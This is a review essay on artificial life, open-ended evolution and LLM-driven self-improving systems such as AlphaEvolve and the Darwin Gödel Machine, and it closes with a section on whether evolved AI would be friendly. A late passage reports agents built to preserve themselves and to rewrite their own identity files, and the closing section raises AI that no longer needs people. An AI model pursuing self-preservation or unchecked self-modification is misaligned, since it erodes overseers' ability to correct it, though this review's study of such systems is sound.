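Once a program copies itself, its copies can inherit changes, some of which affect how many more copies appear. Heredity and selection then begin without anyone adding them. The team saw this clearly when it simulated the Z80, a processor from the 1970s. The first replicators copied themselves through the stack, a temporary storage area that happened to lie at the partner's end of memory. Several variants usually coexisted until replicators using the chip's instruction for copying whole blocks of memory replaced them.

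In another experiment, all the code lay on one long tape, and the computer started running it at random positions. Replicators tended to have a long stretch of code that did nothing, followed by a short working part. A run that starts in the middle of the working part usually fails. The idle stretch probably helps by making such starts rarer, but it also leaves room for fewer copies. Selection often produces such compromises, and here it did so without an explicit fitness score.

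These soups are good evidence that function can begin without built-in heredity. But the function is narrow, because the improvements Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe all concern copying.

### The 2026 reanalysis

Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), a Google team that included two of the same researchers, later asked in *BFF* whether the soup is a good way to find replicators. They developed a test that recognizes a single replicator, which let them distinguish its first appearance from its takeover. The test runs a program against random noise, then runs the resulting copy against fresh noise, and continues for five generations in nine separate trials. A program passes if at least 48 of its 64 bytes are preserved consistently.

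The team then compared the soup with simply generating random programs and testing each one. On average, the first replicator appeared after this many tests:

| Source of programs | Programs tested |
|---|---|
| Interaction in the soup | 5 million |
| Random strings, all byte values equally likely | 29 million |
| Random strings, with the mix of bytes the soup writes shortly before a takeover | 1.7 million |
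| Random strings, about half instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because it can set the two pointers exactly one program apart, so the copy lands in the right place. Knierim and colleagues describe the last method as about 25 times as efficient as the soup, but they count interactions for the soup and programs for the sampling. Each interaction produces two programs to test, so the factor is about 53 when both are counted in programs.

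Sampling replaces every byte at each try, whereas an interaction in the main version of the soup changes only 1 or 2 bytes in 100 before a takeover. Knierim and colleagues therefore also tried random mutation at similar rates, with no interaction between programs:

| Mix of bytes | Programs tested, 1% mutation | Programs tested, 2% mutation |
|---|---|---|
| All values equally likely | 440 million | 200 million |
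| The soup's own mix | 19 million | 10 million |
| About half instructions | 4.1 million | 2.1 million |
| The same, with 64 added | 990,000 | 520,000 |

The soup needs 5 million tests. Mutation needs fewer only with the two mixes of values that people tuned. When all values are equally likely, mutation needs 40 to 88 times as many tests as the soup.

Knierim and colleagues conclude that interaction in this soup is not an unusually powerful kind of search. That is fair if the alternative is a programmer who knows the language. But the tuned mixes reflect some knowledge of what a replicator needs, and claims about self-organization are about what happens when nobody supplies that knowledge. In that case interaction did help, because it shifted the soup's mix of bytes towards one in which replicators are about 17 times as common as in uniformly random strings.

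The team also tested whether the soup assembles replicators from smaller pieces. They looked for mergers, in which a program copies a run of bytes that no program has copied together before. They cancelled any interaction whose merger drew on too many pieces or on too long a chain of earlier mergers. Replicators still appeared, though somewhat more slowly under the tighter limits. Even when all copying was banned and programs could change their bytes only by adding and subtracting, 40% of runs produced a replicator within 50 million epochs. But with mergers blocked, replicators did not take over the soup.

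The first replicator seems to arise mostly by luck. It becomes common only through copying, and the later improvements on the Z80 also depended on copying. This fits the second view well, because the unorganized search only has to find something that can copy itself, and heredity and selection can then build on it.

An experiment from 1953 supports the same conclusion. Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence*, describe how the mathematician Nils Aall Barricelli placed numbers in a row of 512 cells on an early computer at Princeton. Each number copied itself into another cell, at a distance equal to its value. Numbers that collided changed or disappeared, and a number that landed where another had been could copy itself again. Some numbers formed groups that reproduced together, and some of these groups could repair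 themselves. The groups did not keep evolving when the whole row followed one set of rules, but activity lasted longer when different patches followed different rules.

Barricelli also wanted his groups to do something besides reproduce. When two groups competed for the same place, he had them play a simple game called TacTix, with each group's numbers determining its strategy. The strategies improved over the generations because he let only the winners reproduce.

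### Evolution without a score

Other researchers build in copying and remove only the fitness score. *Evolving Self-Organising Agents Without Fitness* (Sharma, 2026) describes Genesis, a system in which 512 simulated agents live on a surface whose chemicals follow the Gray-Scott equations. Each agent senses nearby chemicals and its own energy, and its genome determines whether it then moves, secretes a chemical or stays idle. Larger genomes require more energy, and the program rejects offspring whose genomes require too much.

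An earlier version rewarded agents for gaining energy. In twelve runs of 10,000 generations, Sharma phased this reward out completely. Seven runs stayed active, meaning that some new genetic changes still lasted more than 500 generations, but in all seven the complexity of the agents' behaviour levelled off. Twelve runs are too few to say how often activity continues without the reward, and Sharma's interval for the success rate is 30% to 83%.

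Genesis removed the score but still relied on a good deal of design, including two controllers. One adjusted the constraints to keep 70% to 90% of the population viable. The other pruned lineages that became too dominant, and it reintroduced old genomes when novelty fell too low. Without either of them, the failure rate rose from 42% to more than 90%.

Sharma next asked whether agents could get past the ceiling by changing their surroundings with chemical signals. In ten runs, the secreted chemical spread normally. In ten control runs, secretion used the same amount of energy but released no chemical. After 50,000 generations in each run, complexity had not grown in either group, and the two groups' actions were equally simple. The control makes this a convincing negative result, at least for agents with this type of genome.

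Sharma made some progress past this ceiling by changing the genome. It now encodes a small network that generates the agent's controller, much as genes guide the growth of a body, and mutations can enlarge that network. The program also sorts agents into species and protects new designs from established competitors. In tests with four random seeds, genome complexity and the number of species rose above those in control runs within 5,000 generations. Sharma presents this as preliminary evidence that complexity can grow without a fitness score. Species protection of this kind usually works by dividing a fitness score among similar individuals, and Sharma does not explain what replaces the score.

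Evidence that the added complexity is useful comes from a single seed. The agents' networks grew from about 52 units to 467, and their behaviour became more varied and used energy more efficiently. When Sharma capped the networks at 52 units, progress stopped by generation 1,200. But the large network could lose 80% of its connections without performing worse, and its performance collapsed only at 90%. Sharma takes this as a sign that function is spread across the network, but it could equally mean that much of the network was surplus.

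Agents in Genesis inherit genomes from the beginning, and the constraints determine which offspring survive. The experiments are therefore evidence about whether evolution needs a score set by a designer, but not about whether function could build up without heredity.

### What has to be copied together

Hash Chemistry, a family of models by Hiroki Sayama (the inventor of evoloops) and others, takes nearly the opposite approach. It keeps a score but makes it arbitrary, using a hash function to turn any pattern, whatever its size, into a number with no obvious relation to the pattern's form. In a typical version, two patterns meet, and the one with the higher number copies itself over the other. The number of possible patterns grows so quickly with size that there is nearly always a higher-scoring one left to find. With 1,000 types of cell, a row of two cells can take a million forms and a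 row of three a billion.

*Hash Chemistry* (Horiguchi and Sayama, 2026) reviews the versions of the system so far. In a prototype on a square grid, patterns interacted with their neighbours, but the program did not define where one individual ended and the next began. The patterns did not adapt or grow in any meaningful way. The next version treated every connected clump of filled cells as an individual and copied it as a whole, and the patterns then adapted and grew.

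The rules of competition also changed between these versions, so the comparison does not isolate identity as the cause. Identity is still a plausible explanation, because a successful combination breaks up before it can spread if its cells do not travel together. The Price equation likewise applies only where we can compare the traits of parents and offspring. Something has to keep an individual's parts together when it reproduces, but the program does not have to define individuals, since evoloops hold together through their own structure.

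Selection in these models also needs an advantage that lasts from one contest to the next. Horiguchi and Sayama let the outcome of a contest depend on which two patterns met, as in rock-paper-scissors. When every contest worked this way, patterns stayed small and simple. When a moderate share of contests did, more kinds of pattern appeared than under fixed scores alone, probably because no single pattern could dominate all the others.

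The same experiments show why growth in size is a poor measure of function. On grids up to 300 cells wide, patterns usually settled at two or three cells, although new kinds kept appearing. On grids of 320 to 400 cells, a single structure ran away in half or more of the runs, filling about 65% of the grid. The cause lies in how a contest begins. The program picks two filled cells at random, so a structure with s of the N filled cells takes part with probability

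1 − (1 − s/N)² ≈ 2s/N

when s is much smaller than N. A structure of 1,000 cells therefore enters about a hundred times as many contests as one of 10, which gives it far more chances to copy itself. In the runaway conditions, average size and average score tended to move in opposite directions. The giant structures spread largely because they were already large.

### Local rules found by training

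Some self-organizing systems reliably build intricate forms and repair them. Neural cellular automata, which Risi gave as an example, consist of cells that each store a short list of numbers. A network shared by all the cells updates each list using the cell's own numbers and those of its neighbours. In *Growing Neural Cellular Automata* (2020), Alexander Mordvintsev and colleagues grew an image of a lizard from one cell. No cell contains a picture of the lizard, and no central controller directs its growth.

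The local rule came from training that people designed. The team started with an untrained network, let the pattern grow for several dozen steps and compared the result with the target image. Gradient descent then adjusted the network to reduce the difference, and the cycle repeated thousands of times. The first rules produced a lizard that often fell apart or overgrew if it kept growing for longer, because training had compared it with the target only during that short period. To make the lizard last, the team trained the network on lizards it had already grown, and damaged some of them to make its repairs more reliable.

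Some rules could regrow missing parts without being trained on damage, so self-organization contributed abilities that training had not specifically targeted. But the lizard shape came from a picture used in training. Local interactions built the shape, while gradient descent found one of the rare rules that produce it. For Najarro and Risi's walking robot, evolutionary search found the rules. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues mention that researchers can also train neural cellular automata to copy patterns while preserving variation. In that case, training also supplies the conditions for heredity.

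A trained agent can also guide a self-organizing system from outside. In *The Artificial Experimentalist*, Cvjetko, Hartl and colleagues (2026) worked with Lenia, a cellular automaton in which cells take any value from 0 to 1 and some patterns glide across the grid indefinitely. A random patch on an empty grid vanishes within a few steps. The team trained an agent to add or remove small amounts of activity until a stable pattern formed, and to change a pattern's direction. The patterns maintain themselves but have no tendency to solve mazes. People could use the agent to guide them through one.

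*Directing Open-Ended Evolution in Artificial Life via Multi-Scale Path Divergence* (Akhtyrchenko, Katsnelson and Ustyuzhanin, 2026) presents a formula for one kind of complexity and uses it as a fitness score to choose parameters for a relative of Lenia. The chosen parameters scored higher than random ones. Here too, the local rules could produce a wide range of behaviour, and a search from outside selected what the researchers wanted.

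### Natural induction

None of this rules out a process that builds function without copying or an outside trainer. Buckley, Lewens and colleagues (2024) argue in *Natural Induction* that such a process exists. Their co-authors include Richard Watson, who studies evolution and learning at the University of Southampton, and Michael Levin, whose work on flexible tissues supports the first view. The team wanted an example that did not depend on past selection, so they simulated a network of masses and springs.

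Left alone, the masses move until they reach a position where small shifts no longer reduce the total strain, or energy, in the springs:

V = Σ ½k(r − l)²

Here r is the distance between two connected masses, l is the natural length of the spring between them, and k is its stiffness. The springs usually can't all reach their natural lengths at once, so the masses settle into a compromise. Better compromises may exist, but the network has no way to reach them, like a population stuck on one of Kauffman's local peaks.

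Real springs also give way a little. If something holds a spring of length 10 at 12, its natural length slowly creeps towards 12:

dl/dt = (k/γ)(r − l)

A large γ makes the creep slow. In a network of 15 masses, Buckley and colleagues let the springs creep while the network rested in a single position. Afterwards, the network returned to that position from more than 98% of random starts, so it had formed a memory of the position, although the position was only an arbitrary compromise.

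The result changed when the team disturbed the network repeatedly. They scattered 300 masses at random, let them settle, let the springs give way slightly, and scattered the masses again. Over many rounds, the network settled into better and better compromises. Springs that give way automatically reduce their own strain, so the team tested each new arrangement by restoring the original spring lengths with the masses in place and letting the network settle again. The final arrangements had less strain than any the original network had reached from the same starting points.

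This happens for two reasons. Low-strain arrangements tend to attract the network from more starting points, so it visits them more often, and each visit makes a return more likely. That alone would favour only the best arrangements already visited. But each spring records the distance between one pair of masses, and good arrangements have many of these distances in common. Together, the springs can therefore lead the network to a new arrangement that combines features of several earlier ones. Buckley and colleagues compare this to generalization in a neural network, which can respond sensibly to examples it was not trained on.

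The spring network gets better at finding good solutions with experience, even though it has no population, copying or reward for success. It keeps its gains, which makes it much more powerful than Ashby's homeostat, whose random resets did not make the next reset more likely to succeed.

The improvement was real but limited. In ten runs, the median final result was 3.4 standard deviations better than the original network's average, measured on the logarithm of the energy. If that quantity follows a normal distribution, the original network would do as well about once in 3,000 tries. In a harder test, the team encoded a version of MaxCut, the problem of dividing a network into two parts so that as many connections as possible run between them. Eight of ten runs were more than four standard deviations better than average, a level the original network would reach roughly once in 30,000 tries.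 These odds are rough because real distributions often depart from the normal curve so far from the average.

### How far natural induction reaches

If adaptation means solving problems better with experience, as Buckley and colleagues define it, their simulation shows that adaptation doesn't require natural selection. A strict version of the second view, on which only heredity and selection can turn order into function, is therefore wrong. Adaptation needs some way to retain partial successes and build on them, such as copying or springs that slowly change length.

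The springs, however, can only solve problems of reducing strain. In some of the experiments, the problem came from outside the learning network. Buckley and colleagues represented the problem with rigidly elastic springs and attached weaker, yielding springs to the same masses. This worked because they had built the problem so that a good solution was also a low-strain arrangement. In nature, such a problem could come from surroundings that physically push on a network, but an animal's need to see food exerts no force that would shape its tissues into a lens.

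The method also suits some problems better than others. Each spring connects two masses, and the problems in the simulations consist of constraints between pairs, so what the network learns matches the structure of the problem. Buckley and colleagues acknowledge that it is easy to construct problems that natural induction can't solve. The disturbances must also come at a suitable rate, because the network spends too little time in good arrangements if they are too frequent and visits too few good arrangements if they are too rare. Such conditions seem plausible in nature, though Buckley and colleagues don't claim they are common.

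Watson, Levin and Lewens (2025), in *Evolution by natural induction*, apply the idea to evolution itself and dispute the usual assumption that natural selection produces all evolutionary adaptation. Gabora and Steel, in *Evolution Without Variation and Selection*, make a similar claim about networks of molecules that catalyse one another's formation. They argue that identical networks can undergo cumulative, adaptive and open-ended change by taking in, reworking and releasing products. They concede that this process is more haphazard than natural selection. It also discards no acquired traits, so it is hard to see how the networks would get rid of harmful ones.

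Buckley's springs do not produce open-ended change. The more often the network returns to an arrangement, the more its springs pull it back there, until it settles into one or a few arrangements and rarely reaches new ones. Nothing it has learned passes to another network, so that learning is lost if the network breaks apart.

Combining natural induction with heredity could remove some of these limits. Genes also form networks, and Buckley and colleagues cite earlier work showing that selection on the connections in such networks could solve problems that selection on separate traits could not. They attribute the extra ability to natural induction, since the same feedback produces it in the springs without selection. If they are right, Kauffman's rugged landscapes may limit evolution less than he thought, because organisms can inherit ways of developing that steer them towards better combinations.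 Evolution would still need heredity to pass on those ways of developing.

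## Whether open-ended evolution produces intelligence, and whether it is needed

As far as we know, evolution has produced human-level intelligence only once, and it took billions of years. Researchers have spent decades trying to get something similar from programs that copy themselves inside a computer.

### Tierra and Avida

In 1990 the ecologist Thomas Ray placed a hand-written program of 80 instructions in a simulated computer, Tierra, where it copied itself into free memory. In *Self-Organizing Intelligent Matter*, Gregor and Besse (2021) describe how copying errors produced some programs that copied themselves better, as well as parasites, which reproduced by using other programs' copying code. Hosts then evolved resistance. Hyper-parasites, cooperation and cheating followed, but eventually the innovation petered out.

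Ray gave the programs nothing to do except copy themselves, so selection could favour only programs that were better at copying or at exploiting or resisting other copiers. The replicators in the soups of random programs improved in much the same narrow way.

Avida, a later system that resembles Tierra, also rewards programs for doing calculations. Richard Lenski, who runs the long experiment on bacteria, used it with three colleagues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Complex Features* (2003). Their digital organisms could perform only one logical operation directly. This was NAND, which returns 0 when both of its inputs are 1, and otherwise returns 1. An organism can build any other logic function by combining NANDs. The team rewarded nine functions, of which the hardest was EQU, which returns 1 when its two inputs match. An organism that performed a function ran faster by a factor of

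2^n

where n is the smallest number of NANDs the function requires. Reversing a single input takes one NAND and doubled an organism's speed, while EQU takes five and multiplied it by 32. Faster organisms left more copies.

EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. It never evolved in another 50 populations where the team rewarded only EQU. The first organisms to perform EQU usually differed from their parents by only one or two mutations, but they also depended on many earlier mutations, some of which were harmful when they appeared. The populations reached EQU by different routes, and no particular simpler function was essential.

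This is strong evidence that selection can build a complex function if simpler ones are already useful. But Lenski and his colleagues chose which functions to reward and gave larger rewards for harder ones, so only the route from simple functions to complex ones was left to evolution. In nature, an organism's surroundings and rivals determine which abilities are useful, and POET was an attempt to imitate this by having a program generate new challenges. EQU is also very far from intelligence, since an organism that performs it gives a fixed response to two inputs and learns nothing.

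Gregor and Besse propose a world with no rewards and no built-in individuals, in which groups of simple elements survive if they find some way to spread. They argue that selecting for a set objective tends to destroy diversity, and that even an obvious objective can go wrong. For instance, a simulated predator rewarded for each birth might kill its young so that it could have more.

However, they doubt that intelligent life could evolve from very simple rules in a practical amount of time, so they put a small neural network in every element of their world from the start. Evolution would only have to connect and adjust these networks and would not first have to produce something like a neuron. This shortcut is sensible, but engineers would be providing one of the main ingredients of intelligence.

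### What life on Earth can tell us

Evolution produced intelligence on Earth, but this does not show that it does so fairly often, as Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom explain in *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). Whether intelligence evolves on one suitable planet in a hundred or only one in a quadrillion, it will evolve somewhere in a large enough universe. Everyone able to ask the question will live on a planet where it did. We would therefore find that intelligence had evolved on our planet whether this was common or extraordinarily rare.

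Philosophers disagree about how much this weakens the argument. Under the self-indication assumption, our existence is evidence for hypotheses that predict more observers. If intelligence evolves on one planet in a hundred, it should exist on 10 trillion times as many planets as if it evolves on one in a quadrillion, so the assumption strongly favours the higher rate. Critics reply that the same reasoning would let us settle questions about the size of the universe without observing it.

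Other animals provide evidence that depends less on this dispute. Octopuses and crows solve problems well, although the last common ancestor of octopuses and humans lived more than 500 million years ago and had at most a very simple nervous system. We could have existed even if octopuses had been stupid, so their abilities suggest that evolution can produce moderate intelligence fairly readily. We can't infer from this how likely the later steps to language and science were, because those happened only in our lineage.

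Shulman and Bostrom also consider timing. Suppose intelligent life requires n steps, each so unlikely that it would normally take much longer than a planet stays habitable. On the few planets where all n steps occur within the habitable period T, the average gap between them is

T / (n + 1)

and on average an equal gap remains after the last step. If Earth stays habitable for about 5.5 billion years in total, with about one billion left, this formula suggests four or five such steps. Humans appeared about 600 million years after the first nervous systems, which is less than one average gap. It would be surprising if several extremely unlikely steps had all occurred in that time.

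Shulman and Bostrom seem right to conclude that a weaker, probabilistic version of the argument survives. Life on Earth gives some reason to think that the path from simple brains to complex ones is not absurdly improbable. But a process that works on a planet may still require far more computation than computers can provide.

### How much computation evolution used

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation evolution used to produce intelligence in *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020). She counted the computation done by the nervous systems of all our ancestors and the animals living alongside them. Most of these animals were tiny, so she assumed about 10^21 of them at any time, each performing about 10^4 operations per second. Over roughly a billion years, this comes to about 10^41 operations.

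The largest published estimates for training a single AI model are about 5 × 10^26 operations, and Cotra's figure is about 200 trillion times that. If training computation grew fivefold every year, closing the gap would take about 20 years and require enormous increases in chips and electricity.

Repeating evolution could take even more computation than Cotra estimates. Cotra's figure counts the computation done in nervous systems, but a simulation would also have to model the animals' bodies and surroundings. And if Earth was unusually lucky, we might have to simulate evolution many times before it produced intelligence.

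There are also good reasons to expect a shorter route to intelligence. Natural selection was not directed at intelligence, and many of the adaptations it produced served digestion, disease resistance and other functions that an engineer could leave out. Each life also provides little information about which connections in an animal's brain should change, because its number of offspring depends on all its traits and a great deal of luck.

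Gradient descent gets much more information from each trial than evolution does, because it calculates how a small change in every connection would affect the error. In a network with a billion connections, a small random change moves on average only about 1/40,000 as far along the most useful direction as a gradient step of the same size, and half the time it increases the error. Calculating the gradient takes only a few times as much computation as running the network once. This advantage requires an objective that engineers can measure and a network they can adjust smoothly, but modern AI training usually meets both conditions.

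### The case for designed training

Designed training has produced the leading AI systems of 2026. A large language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection, most of it written by people. Further training rewards answers that people prefer or that pass automatic tests. Engineers choose the architecture, data and objectives, and a single procedure corrects every connection in the network. This process doesn't require a population of models that reproduce, a world that keeps generating new challenges, or parts that organize themselves without a central objective.

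The resulting models can do difficult technical work with little guidance. For example, Yu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, gave the language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro a crude program that trained a small neural network to steer a search for solutions to optimization problems. The language model rewrote the code over 100 rounds, and Yu and colleagues report that its best versions beat the leading human-designed programs on three kinds of problem. Their system kept earlier versions to build on, so evolution-like search contributed to the result. But the language model's ability to understand a whole software project and suggest sensible changes came from its training.

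The breadth of language models further strengthens the case. The same kind of model can write software, discuss history and plan an experiment, so it does far better by Legg and Hutter's standard than anything that has evolved in Tierra or Avida. Even researchers in artificial life now build on language models. In *OpenLife* (June 2026), Masumori, Doi and colleagues explained that their agents need to store mainly what is specific to their own lives, because the underlying model "already carries a vast prior" about how the world works.

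If today's language models have some general intelligence, then engineers can reach at least that level without running open-ended evolution themselves.

### Two replies

Supporters of open-ended evolution can answer that language models' training data came from it. Evolution produced the human brain, and human culture has kept producing new ideas ever since. A language model learns from the results, so its builders may have relied on the products of an open-ended process.

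This is a good argument that open-ended processes contributed to modern AI, but it doesn't show that engineers need to run another one. A model can learn from human writing without repeating the history of culture, just as a student can learn calculus without repeating the centuries of work that led to it.

The reply is stronger for abilities that no human has. Hughes and colleagues argue that a fixed dataset cannot take AI indefinitely beyond what people know, so a superhuman system must keep generating new knowledge for itself. But AlphaGo, which they count as open-ended, improved through training that its builders designed, with the fixed objective of winning at Go. If such training counts as open-ended, designed training and open-endedness are not really alternatives. This leaves open whether progress also requires goals that change as the system learns.

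Another reply is that neural networks self-organize during training. Engineers specify what a network should achieve, but not most of the structure that forms inside it. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small network that had learned to add numbers that wrap around, as hours do on a clock. They found that it represented the numbers as angles and combined them using trigonometry, a method nobody had programmed into it.

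Such discoveries show that intelligent systems do not need a designer who understands every part. They are weaker evidence that self-organization can replace designed training, because people chose the objective and gradient descent shaped the network's parts to serve it. People also chose the target for the neural cellular automata that grow a lizard, and training produced the structure.

### Language models as a source of variation

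Some researchers combine the two approaches by using language models to generate variations and an evolutionary program to select which ones to build on. These hybrids can produce impressive results, but the evolutionary process accounts only for what it adds to the model's existing abilities.

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a hybrid that Google DeepMind developed to improve algorithms. A user supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which runs each candidate and gives it one or more scores. AlphaEvolve then repeats the following steps:

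1. It chooses a parent program from its database, along with other programs to serve as inspiration.
2. It shows these to a Gemini language model, usually with their scores, and asks for changes to the parent.
3. It applies the changes and runs the evaluator on the new program.
4. It adds promising programs to the database, where they can become parents in turn.

The database provides heredity and the scores provide selection. The language model replaces the random mutations of ordinary evolution with educated guesses.

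One of AlphaEvolve's best-known results is a way to multiply two 4 by 4 matrices (grids of numbers) with 48 multiplications of individual numbers when those numbers are complex. The standard way takes 64, and applying a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 reduces this to 49. Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and found a better one on about 20%. At Google, it improved the scheduling of work in data centres and sped up the training of the language model it relies on.

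AlphaEvolve is not open-ended in the way that life on Earth is, because people set the problem and decide what counts as an improvement. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the user typically provides the evaluator. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months working out the constraints and rewards that would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Like Lenski's team with Avida, they had to reward partial success.

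The language model also matters a great deal. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, used millions of suggestions from smaller models and gained nothing from larger ones. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands, and Novikov and colleagues found that it improves as the underlying model does. The two systems differ in other ways, so we can't tell from this comparison exactly how much the model contributed.

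*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) tests the contribution of evolution more directly by comparing evolutionary systems with two simpler methods on the same budget. One generates many separate programs with a language model and keeps the best. The other shows the model some programs that ran successfully and asks for more. In every setting, at least one of these methods matched or beat the evolutionary system. The second method still has a basic form of heredity, so the result does not prove that retention is useless, but it does suggest that more elaborate evolutionary machinery often adds little. Changing the space of possible programs, which people normally choose in advance, made more difference.

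Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, examined 121 runs of four such systems, each lasting 100 rounds, on problems in mathematics and competitive programming. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines the model added were exact copies of lines it had deleted earlier in the same lineage. Most of the effort went into branches that contributed nothing to the final program. The winning program was usually only four to six steps from the starting one.

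Many improvements consisted of better numerical settings. Changes to a program's structure were more likely than other edits to raise its score, but the models more often adjusted numbers. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of mathematical runs and tuned them with a standard method that tried only 24 combinations of settings. In 13 of 15 cases, tuning one of these programs matched or beat the best result of the whole run. In one case, the evolutionary search had reached a score of 0.521 after 100 rounds, while an intermediate program scored 0.886 after tuning.

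Earlier rounds still seem to have helped. When the team repeated the exact prompt that had led to a breakthrough, the model almost never wrote the same program, but its new programs typically recovered about three-quarters of the original score. Those prompts included material preserved by the search, so some of the gain could come from heredity and some from what the model already knew. Pelleriti and colleagues conclude that the structural gains depend more on the path of the search than on any single program. Their tuning results apply only to mathematics, and AlphaEvolve was not among the four systems.

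### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In AlphaEvolve, the program being improved is usually separate from the one that improves it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) combines these roles. It is meant as a practical version of an older idea, the Gödel machine, which would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change would help. Such proofs are rarely possible, so the newer system tests each change by experiment.

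It starts with a single coding agent, a language model with software that lets it read files, edit code and run commands. The language model never changes. In each round, the system chooses an agent from its archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The chosen agent reviews the record of its own failures, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. This produces a new agent, which the system tests on programming tasks. Any new agent that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

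Over 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the best evolved agent solved 30.7% of the full set, up from 14.2% at the start. The agents had acquired more precise editing tools and learned to make several attempts and choose the best. These changes are useful, but human engineers add similar ones to such agents.

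Zhang and colleagues tested the system with one part removed at a time. When the original agent made all the modifications, performance improved early and then levelled off, which suggests that better agents were also better at making further improvements. When the system had no archive and always modified its latest working version, one bad change made later progress harder. Each of these versions did worse than the complete system on both benchmarks. The lineage of the best SWE-bench agent included two drops in performance, and selection for immediate gains might have stopped it there.

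The evolved agent also worked with language models that had played no part in the search. Its SWE-bench scores help separate the contribution of the model from that of the evolved software:

| Language model | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used in the search | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |

With the starting software, changing the model made little difference. The evolved software helped all three models, adding about 40 percentage points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 10 for o3-mini. Evolution accounts for much of these gains, since the models were just as capable before the search began. But it worked by making better use of abilities that came from designed training.

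The tests may exaggerate how general the improvement is. Zhang and colleagues note that SWE-bench is probably in the training data of language models. Their agents did improve on a benchmark they had not evolved on, but sometimes only a little. The agent evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, up from 20%. A single SWE-bench run took about two weeks and was expensive, and the final agent still fell short of the best commercial ones.

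The system's open-endedness is also limited, because the benchmark is fixed and the agents cannot change the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. Zhang and colleagues suggest that later versions could let the tasks evolve alongside the agents, or let an agent retrain its own language model.

Some successors let more of the process change. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes, evaluates an agent partly by its descendants. This makes sense if the agent with the best current score does not produce the best descendants, as the two drops in the original system suggest. Live-SWE-Agent makes changes while it works on a task, mainly by creating tools for itself.

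Hyperagents, another successor, can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. Yu and colleagues adopt this idea in a system where a task agent rewrites the optimization program and a "hyper agent" rewrites both the task agent's instructions and its own. In principle, improvements in how the system searches could then accumulate too. But both agents run on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and neither changes the model. People still provide the score the system uses to judge the resulting programs.

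### Agents without set goals

A few researchers have given language models no task. Masumori and colleagues have run six agents on the internet since early 2026, each with a limited budget for computation. An agent that spends its whole budget counts as dead, so it has a reason to save or earn money. Each agent keeps long-term memories and can rewrite the files that describe who it is and how it should act. In about twelve weeks, the agents developed different characters, formed relationships and earned a first small income.

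Masumori and colleagues call this a proof of concept, not a controlled experiment. They removed default instructions that discouraged the agents from trying to preserve themselves, and people created accounts for the agents and fixed their failures. The project is mainly about how individual agents keep themselves going, and the changes it reports come more from memory and self-editing than from selection among reproducing agents.

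*TerraLingua* (2026) comes closer to an evolving population. It describes a simulated world that starts with 20 agents, all controlled by the same language model. An agent needs food, lives for at most 100 time steps and can use energy to produce offspring. The offspring inherit its personality with small random changes. This personality is a list of numbers for traits such as openness and dominance. Agents can also write notes, which others can read and edit long after the writer has died.

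In the main version, the agents received minimal guidance about what to do. They wrote notes about food, then plans for sharing it, and occasionally rules and manifestos. Some notes led to long chains in which each new note drew on earlier ones. The longest chain in each run averaged 175 steps. Populations in this version lasted an average of 1,671 time steps, with five runs for each set of conditions.

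This balance failed in two other versions. Agents told to be creative wrote more notes but neglected food and reproduction, and their populations lasted only 108 steps on average. When food was plentiful and agents could remember more of their past, populations lasted 419 steps. A larger share of these agents' notes were highly original, but the agents built on earlier notes less often.

The most informative comparison is with a version in which agents could write notes but not read existing ones. Lines of descent stayed short in that version, as expected, because agents could not build on earlier notes. The notes were also less complex, scoring 0.60 on an index of vocabulary, grammar and information content, compared with 0.68 in the main version. Access to existing notes therefore seems to have added complexity that the language model did not produce without it.

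The inherited personalities appear to have mattered less. When the researchers removed them, the complexity of the notes remained 0.68. The language model's internal connections never changed, so the accumulation took place mostly in the notes, as a kind of cultural evolution. The model still supplied much of their content, because it had learned from human writing what wikis, constitutions and manifestos look like. *TerraLingua* also attributes the agents' usual friendliness to the way developers train such models.

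It is also unclear whether this culture made the agents more capable. Populations that could not read the notes survived longer, for an average of 2,251 steps, possibly because their agents had less to process. Other language models classified the notes as original or descended from earlier ones, so those measurements may also reflect those models' tendencies. A better test would be to give new agents the notes from the end of a long run and check whether they can solve problems that the same model cannot solve without the notes.

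## Whether self-organizing or evolving systems would turn out friendly

The agents in *TerraLingua* were probably friendly because of training that people designed. A system that organized itself or evolved from scratch would not have had that training. It would reliably respect human interests, even when it could gain by ignoring them, only if something in the process that formed it caused it to.

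### The hopeful case

The futurist John Smart and the philosopher Clément Vidal, who founded the Evo Devo Universe research community, expect networked intelligence to develop ethics. Minds that depend on one another do better if they can trust one another, so a network of advanced minds might develop moral rules without anyone programming them, much as human societies did. There is some historical support for this, since many societies that once kept slaves or tortured criminals gave up those practices as they became more connected.

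But rules that grow out of mutual dependence mainly protect those on whom others depend. Ants cooperate within a colony, but in many species they kill ants from neighbouring colonies. The most connected human societies raise billions of animals in factory farms, although few people doubt that those animals suffer. If machines became much more capable than people and no longer needed them, people could end up in the animals' position.

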